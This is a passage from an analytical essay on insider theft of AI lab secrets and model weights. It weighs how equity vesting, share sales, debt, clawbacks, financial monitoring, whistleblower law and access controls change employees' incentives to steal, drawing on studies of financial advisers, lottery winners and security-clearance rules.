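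The relationship was stronger among advisers whose careers were at less risk from misconduct, as the deterrence theory predicts for people with little future pay to lose. It was also stronger among those who found it harder to borrow. If loss of wealth alone mattered, the ability to borrow should have made little difference, so lack of cash probably mattered too. Ben has lost wealth and is short of cash, and he has already borrowed against his shares.

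However, misconduct is much easier for an adviser than selling model weights would be for Ben. An adviser can churn an account by making a few extra trades at an ordinary desk, and can stop at any time. About 7% of American advisers had a record of misconduct in the decade to 2015, whereas insider theft at AI labs is presumably far rarer. So even if serious money trouble doubled the risk, almost nobody in that position would steal anything.

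Evidence from much poorer people also suggests that the timing of money matters. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which crime for financial gain rose towards the end of the payment cycle for government benefits, when recipients were running out of cash even though their yearly income had not changed.

### Debt and unexplained wealth

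The US government has long treated money trouble as a security risk. Anyone who needs a security clearance, which allows access to classified information, has to satisfy the 13 current guidelines (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2017). Guideline F covers finances.

An agency may worry about an employee's debt for several reasons. The most obvious is that someone who is overextended is more likely to do something illegal to raise money. But people who live beyond their means may also lack self-control or judgement, or be unwilling to follow rules, and debt can be a symptom of another problem, such as gambling, alcohol or drugs. An agency may therefore be concerned that a debtor might handle secrets carelessly, even if they would never sell them.

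Guideline F covers people who can't pay their debts and people who can but won't, as well as unpaid taxes, fraud, frivolous spending and borrowing to gamble. The debts can be small by the standards of an AI lab. The Federation of American Scientists describes two applicants whom the Department of Defense turned down, one over unpaid debts of about $24,000 and the other over $87,517. Ben's shortfall is 35 times the smaller debt.

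Debt does not automatically disqualify anyone from getting a security clearance. According to *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, officials weigh everything they know about a person, but resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. It helps if the cause was beyond the applicant's control, such as illness, divorce or a business downturn, and the applicant responded responsibly. A payment plan with the tax authority also helps if the applicant keeps to it. Ben could probably satisfy these conditions if he acted quickly, though officials might ask why he had borrowed against shares he couldn't sell. Officials still apply the financial guideline regularly. In August, for example, an administrative judge, Ross (2026), granted a clearance to an applicant who had resolved the financial concerns about them.

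Guideline F also treats unexplained wealth as a concern, because it might mean that someone is already spying, whereas debt might lead them to start. ClearanceJobs' *Why You Should Always Self Report an Inheritance* (2020) suggests that a diligent colleague of the CIA's Aldrich Ames probably noticed his affluence and explained it away. A separate directive that took effect in 2017 requires people with clearances to report such signs in their colleagues.

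The concern is wealth that nobody can account for. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 15-05565* (2017), a defence contractor's employee had stored about 250 ounces of gold in his basement for a friend from graduate school and sold some of it online. He later flew to the Cayman Islands, where he took about $500,000 of the friend's gold from a safe deposit box to a broker. A judge denied him a clearance, partly because he had no documents to prove that it was all legal. The appeal board reversed the decision. The gold belonged to the friend, who had inherited a fortune, and the employee had disclosed the arrangement himself. He lived within his means and drove a 20-year-old car. One of the three appeal judges preferred a new hearing.

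By this standard, an engineer who makes $11 million in a company's tender offer raises no concern, because the money has a legal source and the company has a record of it. But legitimate wealth can hide illicit payments. Ames's Jaguar and the house he bought in cash should have looked odd on a government salary, but neither would stand out at Anthropic after its listing. If a foreign government paid an employee $1 million, the neighbours would assume that the money came from shares. To notice the payment, someone would have to compare the employee's spending and bank accounts with what they had made from selling shares.

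Guideline F sets out what officials should consider. It is not itself evidence that debt predicts spying, which the espionage record cannot show either.

### What lottery winners did

In the United States, men in the bottom tenth of incomes are about 60 times as likely as men in the top tenth to receive a prison sentence within five years. In Sweden the ratio is about 20. Poor and rich people differ in many ways besides money, including education, health and where they grew up, so these figures alone don't show that making people richer would make them more law-abiding.

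Lotteries can separate the effect of money from these differences, because chance decides who wins. Cesarini and colleagues matched 280,783 Swedish lottery players to their criminal records. They divided the players into groups in which only luck determined the size of the prize. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with up to 100 people of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets and won nothing. They published their plan for the Swedish analysis before linking the lottery data to the criminal records, so they could not choose a method that gave the answer they wanted.

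The American data did not include how many tickets people bought, so the researchers compared people who won large prizes between 2011 and 2014 with people who won small ones in that period. They then subtracted the difference, over the same years, between future winners of large and small prizes who would not win until 2019 to 2022. This second step should remove differences between the two groups that the prizes did not cause.

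The table shows the effect of winning $100,000 after tax. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Outcome within seven years | Average rate | Best estimate | Largest fall within the 95% interval | Largest rise within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: any conviction | 3.77% | +0.19 | −0.11 | +0.48 |
| Sweden: conviction for a crime for economic gain | 0.95% | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.18 |
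| United States: prison sentence | 1.15% | +0.04 | −0.07 | +0.16 |

None of the estimates is significantly different from zero. The Swedish result for all crimes rules out a fall of more than 0.11 percentage points, which would take the conviction rate from 3.77% to 3.66%, but it doesn't rule out a larger rise. The result for economic crime is less conclusive because such convictions are rarer, so a fall of 0.13 percentage points would be about 13% of the average rate.

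*Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used only the Swedish data. It ruled out an effect even a fifth as large as the difference in convictions between richer and poorer Swedes would suggest. Something other than money itself must therefore cause most of that difference.

Economic theory doesn't predict whether wealth makes people more or less likely to steal, because it may make them more willing to take risks but may also make prison seem worse.

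The money might have made winners more honest, so that they committed fewer crimes, or it might have helped them escape conviction by paying for better lawyers. Cesarini and colleagues checked for the second possibility by looking at whether the police had suspected winners of a crime, since a lawyer has less influence at that stage. They again found no significant effect, but the estimate was imprecise and pointed to slightly fewer suspicions.

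These results are hard to apply to tender offers. Only 20 of the Swedish prizes were worth more than $1 million, and the main American analysis excluded sums above that, whereas sellers at OpenAI in 2025 received an average of $11 million. More than half of the Swedes with convictions had committed traffic offences. Most lottery players also had no access to billion-dollar secrets, and their prizes didn't come from an employer, so winning gave them no reason to feel more grateful to their employer or less afraid of it.

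The lottery results do not necessarily contradict the study of financial advisers. The advisers had suffered a loss, and those who struggled to borrow reacted most strongly, whereas most lottery winners were probably not in trouble when they won. Money might reduce crime mainly when it gets someone out of a crisis. This is uncertain, because winning did not significantly reduce crime among people with low incomes either. In the poorest tenth of the Swedish sample, convictions rose after a win, though this result came from one of many exploratory tests and may be due to chance.

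### What a share sale changes

If Ben's company had held a tender offer in March, he could have sold enough shares to pay the tax and buy the house without a loan. A sale like this removes a motive that a buyer of secrets could have used. It helps employees with a lot of stock and little cash the most, and doesn't help contractors who have no stock.

A large share sale makes dismissal less frightening. An employee with a mortgage and no savings needs next month's salary, but a colleague with $10 million in the bank does not, so the threat of dismissal may work best on a lab's poorest staff. The richer employee also has less reason to accept a bribe, and in the logarithmic model of wealth these two effects nearly cancel. Deterrence then depends mostly on prison, disgrace and conscience.

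Money also makes it easier to leave. Even if tax took half of an $11 million sale, the remaining $5.5 million could provide $165,000 a year at a return of 3%. Some sellers will retire, start companies or work on something they care about more. But lottery winners mostly keep working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that Swedish winners earned only modestly less from work. The drop began at once and lasted for years, and it was similar across ages and education levels.

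Going public seems to affect technical staff more strongly. The finance researcher Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that had planned to but withdrew, often because the stock market had fallen. Those that went public lost more of their skilled inventors, although they also attracted new ones. Some of the inventors who left may have done so because they were rich, and others because they disliked working for a public company.

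A rich suspect can afford to hire good lawyers or flee abroad. This could reduce both the chance of conviction and the length of the sentence, which are the deterrents that remain after an employee resigns. But a suspect whose wealth is in American shares could lose access to it by fleeing, because a court can freeze the account and a lock-up may prevent them from selling first. A suspect also doesn't need a fortune to escape. Ali Alzabarah, the Twitter engineer who flew to Saudi Arabia, needed a government willing to shelter him more than he needed money.

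Share sales can also create resentment among people who miss out. OpenAI's two-year wait excluded some staff from the October 2025 sale, and some of them presumably worked beside people who had just received $30 million for much the same job.

To test how people react to learning that colleagues earn more, David Card and three other economists told some University of California employees about a website that listed staff salaries. Those paid less than the median for similar colleagues became less satisfied and more likely to say they were looking for another job, while those paid more became no more satisfied. The economists did not measure theft, so the experiment shows only that comparisons can make people want to leave. A share sale produces far larger gaps than university salaries do, but staff who joined after the cheap options had gone may consider the gap fair.

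Latecomers may also get into debt. The economist Sumit Agarwal and two colleagues found that in Canada, the larger a lottery prize, the more of the winner's close neighbours later went bankrupt. They suggest that the neighbours overspent to keep up. Engineers who hope to sell shares later, and buy a house in the same street as colleagues who already have, could end up in Ben's position.

### What staff did after cashing in

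Little is known about how OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees behaved after selling shares. No public figures show whether sellers were more likely to resign within a year than similar staff who did not sell, and no published survey compares sellers' attitudes before and after the sale. In early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks, and most of its employees' stock was still under lock-up. Reports that wealth might distract staff or cause many to leave are forecasts.

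MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that several of the sellers at OpenAI put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give up ownership of the shares but can recommend which charities receive the money. Someone who does this is probably not trying to accumulate as much as possible. But donors also get a tax deduction that year, which is worth most when they have just sold millions of dollars of stock, and they may still want much more money for themselves.

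Some people also act on their convictions without cashing in first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though OpenAI's terms at the time meant that refusing could cost him his vested equity, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped those terms the following month, after they became public, and said that it would not take back anyone's vested equity. A colleague with $10 million in cash could have made the same choice at much less personal risk, so share sales may lead more people to speak out even if nobody's opinions change.

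None of this is evidence of theft. Employees can lose faith in a company, resign and criticise it in public, yet still return every file. They can also admire the company and misuse its secrets, perhaps by betting on a launch date. American law partly reflects this distinction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't protect people who send the same document to a competitor.

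A lab that treated resignations or criticism as warning signs would mostly investigate honest people, and might give them a grievance. A share sale, like a rival's offer, could still lead to more thefts just by increasing departures. Xuechen Li allegedly copied xAI's files on the day of his second share sale, but he resigned three days later, so the timing is as consistent with a plan to change jobs as with any effect of becoming rich.

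Counting thefts among employees who sold equity would not soon show how likely they are to steal. Even if an investigation proved that none of 600 sellers had stolen anything, the true theft rate for people like them could still be as high as one in 200, or about 26 people at a company the size of Anthropic.

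## Can a lab use pay to reduce the risk of theft?

AI labs already spend so much on pay that changing its form might reduce theft at little extra cost. A lab can change when shares vest, what a thief forfeits and how easily staff can raise cash, and it can ask employees more about their finances. No published study has tested whether these measures reduce theft at an AI lab, so the case for each relies on evidence from other workplaces and on the deterrence condition, a comparison of a thief's gain with what they would lose if caught.

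### Keeping something at stake

A single large grant deters theft least just before it finishes vesting, and smaller annual grants avoid this. For example, suppose one employee receives $4 million of shares every four years and another receives $1 million every year, with each grant vesting evenly over four years and a constant share price. Both eventually have $2 million unvested on average, at the same cost to the company. But the first employee's unvested shares fall from $4 million to nothing before the next grant, while the second's never fall below $1.5 million after the first few years. However, the second employee starts with only $1 million at stake, and might prefer a rival that offers all $4 million on the first day.

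Stretching each annual grant over six years would raise the second employee's average to $3 million. Most people would rather have money sooner, so the lab would probably have to offer more shares to make up for the wait. OpenAI and xAI have also moved in the opposite direction, bringing forward the first vesting date to compete for recruits.

Both changes deter people who want to get richer or to protect what they already expect to receive. They don't deter someone who needs cash now, and longer vesting may make that need worse. They also have little effect on someone who steals to advance a career, because the next employer may replace the lost equity.

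A deferred bonus is cash promised now and paid later. It acts on the same motives and holds its value when the share price falls. The delay also gives the company time to discover a theft, but a one-year delay can be too short. Google caught Linwei Ding in late 2023, about a year and a half after his first uploads, so he would already have received a bonus deferred for one year. British regulators make banks defer part of senior staff's bonuses, partly so that the banks can cancel the money if misconduct comes to light. Deferral is therefore workable, though nobody has shown that it would stop an engineer from copying files.

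People who resign normally lose unvested shares and deferred bonuses whether or not they steal. A lab could instead pay leavers some of this money a year later, unless a court or arbitrator finds that they took confidential files. The researcher in the earlier example, who had decided to leave and had a 30% chance of getting caught, needed to gain about $2.1 million from the theft to break even. If the old employer still owed the researcher $3 million, that figure would rise to $3.4 million. This is one of the few pay measures that could deter someone who steals for a new job. But the lab would be paying people who had joined its competitors, and its best staff would find it easier to leave.

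### Taking pay back

California law treats unvested pay and earned pay differently. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court allowed Citigroup to keep the unvested shares of a stockbroker who had resigned, because he had not yet earned them. The state's Labor Code bars employers from taking back wages that employees have already earned. Since January 2026 California has also voided most new contract terms that make workers repay money when they leave. If the contract meets certain conditions, a lab can still recover the unearned part of a signing bonus, for up to two years, from someone who resigns or is dismissed for misconduct.

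The law on vested shares is less clear. Many companies' plans cancel an employee's vested but unexercised options if the company dismisses the employee for serious misconduct. But a lab can't use forfeiture as a disguised non-compete agreement. In 1965 California's Supreme Court struck down a clause that had ended a retired employee's pension because the employee joined a competitor.

Federal clawback rules don't help much against theft by engineers, because they only make listed companies recover bonuses from executives after accounting errors. New York's law is tougher on disloyal employees. In 2013 a federal judge there ordered Joseph Skowron, a hedge fund manager who had pleaded guilty to insider trading, to repay Morgan Stanley the approximately $31 million it had paid him during his misconduct.

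In theory, a clawback of vested shares is the strongest of the pay measures. If the researcher had another $20 million in vested shares and would lose all of it if caught, the break-even gain would rise from $6.4 million to $15 million. For a researcher about to leave, it would rise from $2.1 million to $10.7 million.

These figures are too high as estimates of what a contract term can add, because a court can already award large damages against a wealthy thief. A clawback mainly makes recovery quicker and easier for the company. That also makes it easier to abuse, since a company that decides for itself who has stolen could seize the shares of someone it merely dislikes. Requiring a finding by a court or arbitrator would reduce this danger but would mean a long wait.

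### OpenAI's threat to vested equity

OpenAI's staff had reason to take this danger seriously. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which quotes Piper's reports, says that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the departing employees had seven days to decide. When one of the two refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company told him instead that it could stop him from selling his equity. He would have kept it, but might have waited years to get any money for it.

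Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Business Insider quoted a California employment lawyer who called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature on them. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew.

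OpenAI backed down within a week of Vox's first report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message telling former staff that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them, but not those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

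The dispute then moved to regulators and Congress. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from speaking to regulators. That August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman to ask whether the company had changed the agreements and how many employees had sought its permission to give information to federal authorities.

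OpenAI's terms were aimed at criticism rather than theft, but they could make any later clawback less effective. Employees who have seen a company threaten vested shares to prevent criticism may doubt that it will use a theft clause only against thieves. A clause that covers only theft, requires proof and explicitly excludes criticism would be more credible.

### Relieving need and resentment

Regular share sales address financial need. A private lab could let staff sell, for example, up to 5% of their vested shares every six months, which would give them dates to plan around. The dates may matter more than the amounts, since employees get into trouble when they borrow against a sale that the company then postpones. The study of financial advisers, whose misconduct rose when their house prices fell, supports relieving this kind of financial pressure. But every sale needs willing buyers and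 makes it easier for staff to leave. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering both letting shareholders sell in the listing itself and setting longer lock-ups than usual. Selling in the listing would help an employee with a tax bill due, while a longer lock-up would make the bill harder to pay.

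Confidential help with debt and tax is cheaper and better targeted. Ben, the engineer who owed tax on shares he could not sell, was $840,000 short until the autumn tender offer. A six-month company loan at 5% would cost him about $21,000 in interest. An adviser might have prevented the problem by telling him to exercise fewer options. American law forbids listed companies from lending to their directors and top executives, but not to ordinary engineers.

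The help has to stay confidential, or the people who most need it will avoid it. An outside firm could provide it without telling the lab's security team who had asked. The lab would miss some information about who is in trouble, but it probably would never have received that information anyway. No one appears to have measured whether such help reduces theft.

Fair pay for lower-paid staff with sensitive access addresses both need and resentment. If a lab paid 200 contractors with broad access an extra $50,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's current annualized staff costs. The raise would add little to what the contractors had to lose. At a 30% chance of detection, it would increase the break-even gain from theft by only about $21,000 for each year they expected to keep the job. A stronger reason to raise pay is that people in the studies of factories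 and shops stole more when they felt unfairly treated or earned less than similar workers nearby. An outside agency pays some contractors, so the lab would have to put a minimum rate in the agency's contract and check that the workers received it.

Better pay cannot make up for poor access controls. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post on lab security, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted to selected organisations. Nothing suggests that the group had bribed anyone.

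### Asking employees about money

A lab could require staff to report outside job offers, which might reveal theft motivated by career advancement. But AI researchers receive offers constantly, and an employee who reports one shows their manager that they may leave. The manager might then withhold a promotion or a new grant, so staff would soon stop reporting offers. A narrower rule would ask staff to report anyone who requested confidential information or offered money for it. The Tesla employee who turned down $1 million made this kind of report.

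Asking about foreign income is easier to justify, especially if everyone has to list their outside jobs, investments and advisory roles on the same form. A Saudi investment firm publicly named Abdulrahman Alfozan as a venture partner five months before OpenAI hired him. An ordinary conflict-of-interest form could have covered that role without asking where he was born. There is no public information on whether he told OpenAI about the role, and holding it was not in itself evidence of wrongdoing.

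A lab could go further and require full financial disclosure. In 1995, the year after the arrest of the CIA's Aldrich Ames, President Clinton ordered this for some officials with access to especially sensitive secrets. From these disclosures, a lab might notice assets that an employee's salary and share sales didn't explain. But thieves can leave accounts off a form, and a private company can't demand bank or tax records from third parties to check it. California does let employers use credit reports for jobs with access to trade secrets, although it restricts them for most other jobs.

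If a security team kept records of employees' debts, divorces and medical bills, a foreign intelligence service would want to steal them. A lab can reduce this risk by collecting this information only from the few people with the most sensitive access and deleting it when they change jobs.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends scaling checks to employees' access. Most staff would need only basic checks, people who work with unreleased models would answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights would face the closest scrutiny, including of their finances. California law complicates this, because an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy of the report. A witness told the US Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they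 don't want to give a counterintelligence report to the person being investigated.

Nationality is a poor proxy for risk. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, so flagging foreign background would cover most of the people a lab most wants to keep. Export rules for defence technology are a better model because their criteria concern conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there.

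Treating people differently because of their citizenship can also be illegal, whichever group benefits. Law360's *OpenAI To Pay $3.2M In DOJ Visa Worker Bias Settlement* reports that OpenAI settled federal allegations that it had favoured workers on temporary visas over American workers.

### Why selling shares is a poor warning sign

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom will steal something important this year. Five is probably far too many, but the number is deliberately high to favor financial monitoring. During the year, 2,500 employees sell shares and 500 resign. Four of the thieves sell shares, so thieves are more likely to sell than their colleagues, and three of the thieves resign.

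| Whom the lab investigates | People | Thieves among them | Share who are thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sells shares | 2,500 | 4 | 1 in 625 |
| Everyone who resigns | 500 | 3 | 1 in 167 |
| Leavers who copied files in an unusual way | 13 | 3 | about 1 in 4 |

Flagging every seller catches four of the five thieves but also 2,496 honest people. If each investigation took ten hours, the lab would spend 25,000 hours on them, about a year's work for a dozen investigators. If the investigators recognised all four thieves but wrongly blamed 1% of the honest people, they would end up with 29 suspects, 25 of them innocent. If the company had one thief instead of five, there would still be 25 innocent suspects and at most one guilty one.

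The last row assumes that all three thieves who resign leave a trace in the logs, and that about ten (2%) of the 497 honest leavers also do something that looks odd, such as backing up family photographs from a work laptop. Copying is a much better signal than a share sale because few honest people copy large amounts of code to a personal account, whereas half the staff in this example sell shares.

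Reviewing access more closely when someone resigns is therefore worthwhile. More than half of the thieves in CERT's study stole within a month of resigning. The lab can check the previous few months of logs and remove access to anything the leaver no longer needs. If it does this for everyone who resigns, nobody has to feel singled out. xAI says it found Xuechen Li's alleged copying ten days after he left. A check on the day he resigned might have found it before he left.

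A review at each share sale would add much less, because a sale is such weak evidence of who might steal. If the lab wants to check occasionally on people who stay, it could pick them at random from everyone with sensitive access. Thieves then couldn't avoid a review by delaying a sale.

Monitoring can also damage the loyalty that keeps most people honest. Suppose the researcher with the large grant would find being a thief as bad as losing $1 million, and so breaks even if the theft brings in about $7.9 million. A programme of questions about the researcher's finances raises the chance of detection from 30% to 35%, but causes so much offence that the researcher would no longer feel any discomfort about stealing. The break-even gain is then about $8.1 million, so the programme has barely increased the deterrent.

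### When equity discourages people from reporting wrongdoing

Equity may also deter people from reporting wrongdoing by their employer. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options that companies gave to ordinary staff. The sample covered 784 cases in 663 American companies whose shareholders sued them between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*. Fortune (2017) reports that companies accused of misreporting granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that were not accused. Companies where no insider blew the whistle had granted 78% more options than companies where one did.

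Call and colleagues think the options discouraged whistleblowing, because exposing a fraud lowers the share price and with it the value of the employee's own options. But in a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan considers the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. For example, growing companies may grant more options for ordinary reasons. It is also hard to tell whether staff kept quiet or had nothing to report, since some of the accused companies may have done nothing wrong.

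*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* considers whether executives with stock might instead be more willing to report a fraud, since long-term shareholders should want someone to stop it before it grows. An AI lab employee with shares that vest over four years might likewise report a dangerous model to prevent a scandal that would ruin the company.

Unvested equity can even deter an honest report more than a theft. A thief with $6 million unvested and a 30% chance of getting caught expects to lose $1.8 million of it. The company already knows the identity of someone who reports wrongdoing under their own name. If that person has the same unvested equity and thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will find a reason to dismiss them, they expect to lose $3 million. Conscience has the opposite effect, since it discourages theft but encourages reporting.

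People can also disagree about which of the two has happened. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over confidential information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They also warned that the firings might have a chilling effect on other staff (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Nobody has publicly suggested that they did it for money.

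The law may not protect employees who leak information, even if their motives were good. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), says that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. The state's general whistleblower law covers only suspected breaches of the law, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

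California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger, even when no law has been broken. But Sayidali and colleagues note that the threshold for a catastrophic danger is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency, which can pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties in large cases. Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. A similar amendment to the annual defence bill would cover contractors as well. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in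 August 2026.

A lab that relies on forfeiture can reduce the conflict by promising that no one will ever lose shares for making a legally protected report. It could also let an employee's shares keep vesting while an outsider investigates the complaint. Some thieves might file a report first to protect themselves, so the promise should cover the report but not unrelated copying.

### Pay compared with locks and logs

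The deterrence condition lets a lab directly compare giving more equity with improving detection. The table gives break-even gains in millions of dollars for three people with access to the same secret. The researcher who is staying has $15 million to lose in total, the one who has decided to leave has $5 million, and the contractor has $1 million. The contractor doesn't receive the extra shares.

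| | Researcher staying | Researcher leaving | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of detection | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Each researcher gets another $6 million unvested | 9.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of detection doubles to 60% | 22.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Better detection reduces the risk of theft by all three people, while extra equity reduces it for only one. For the researcher who is staying, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 37.5% would reduce the risk as much as the extra $6 million in stock. Giving 100 researchers that much stock would cost $600 million, which could fund extensive log analysis instead.

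Limiting access reduces the risk even from someone who ignores the odds. If each of 200 people with access to the weights has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the lab's risk that year is about 2%. Cutting the number to 20 reduces the risk to 0.2%, provided that the remaining 20 are no more likely to steal than the rest. No study of pay shows a fall in theft close to this 90% reduction. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would reduce the risk further, since a buyer would have to corrupt or deceive both.

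A lab can also limit how fast data leaves its network. At one megabit per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about six months. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025, along with two-person approval for access to weights. But at the same time it exempted its security standard from having to protect against insiders with ready access to the systems that handle the weights. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on preventing sabotage of AI models, recommends access controls, logs that nobody can alter and insider threat programmes.

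The labs have recently put more effort into controls like these. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks, and says it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building. In a filing before its listing, Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed groups might pressure employees after they join, and that some applicants use false identities. More equity would do little to stop an applicant who was already working for someone else.

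Security controls slow down honest researchers, who may need a colleague's approval to run an experiment or may lose access to code that would have given them an idea. The controls also do little to protect a training method simple enough to describe in a sentence. Pay has an advantage in protecting such secrets because it can persuade the researchers who know them to stay.
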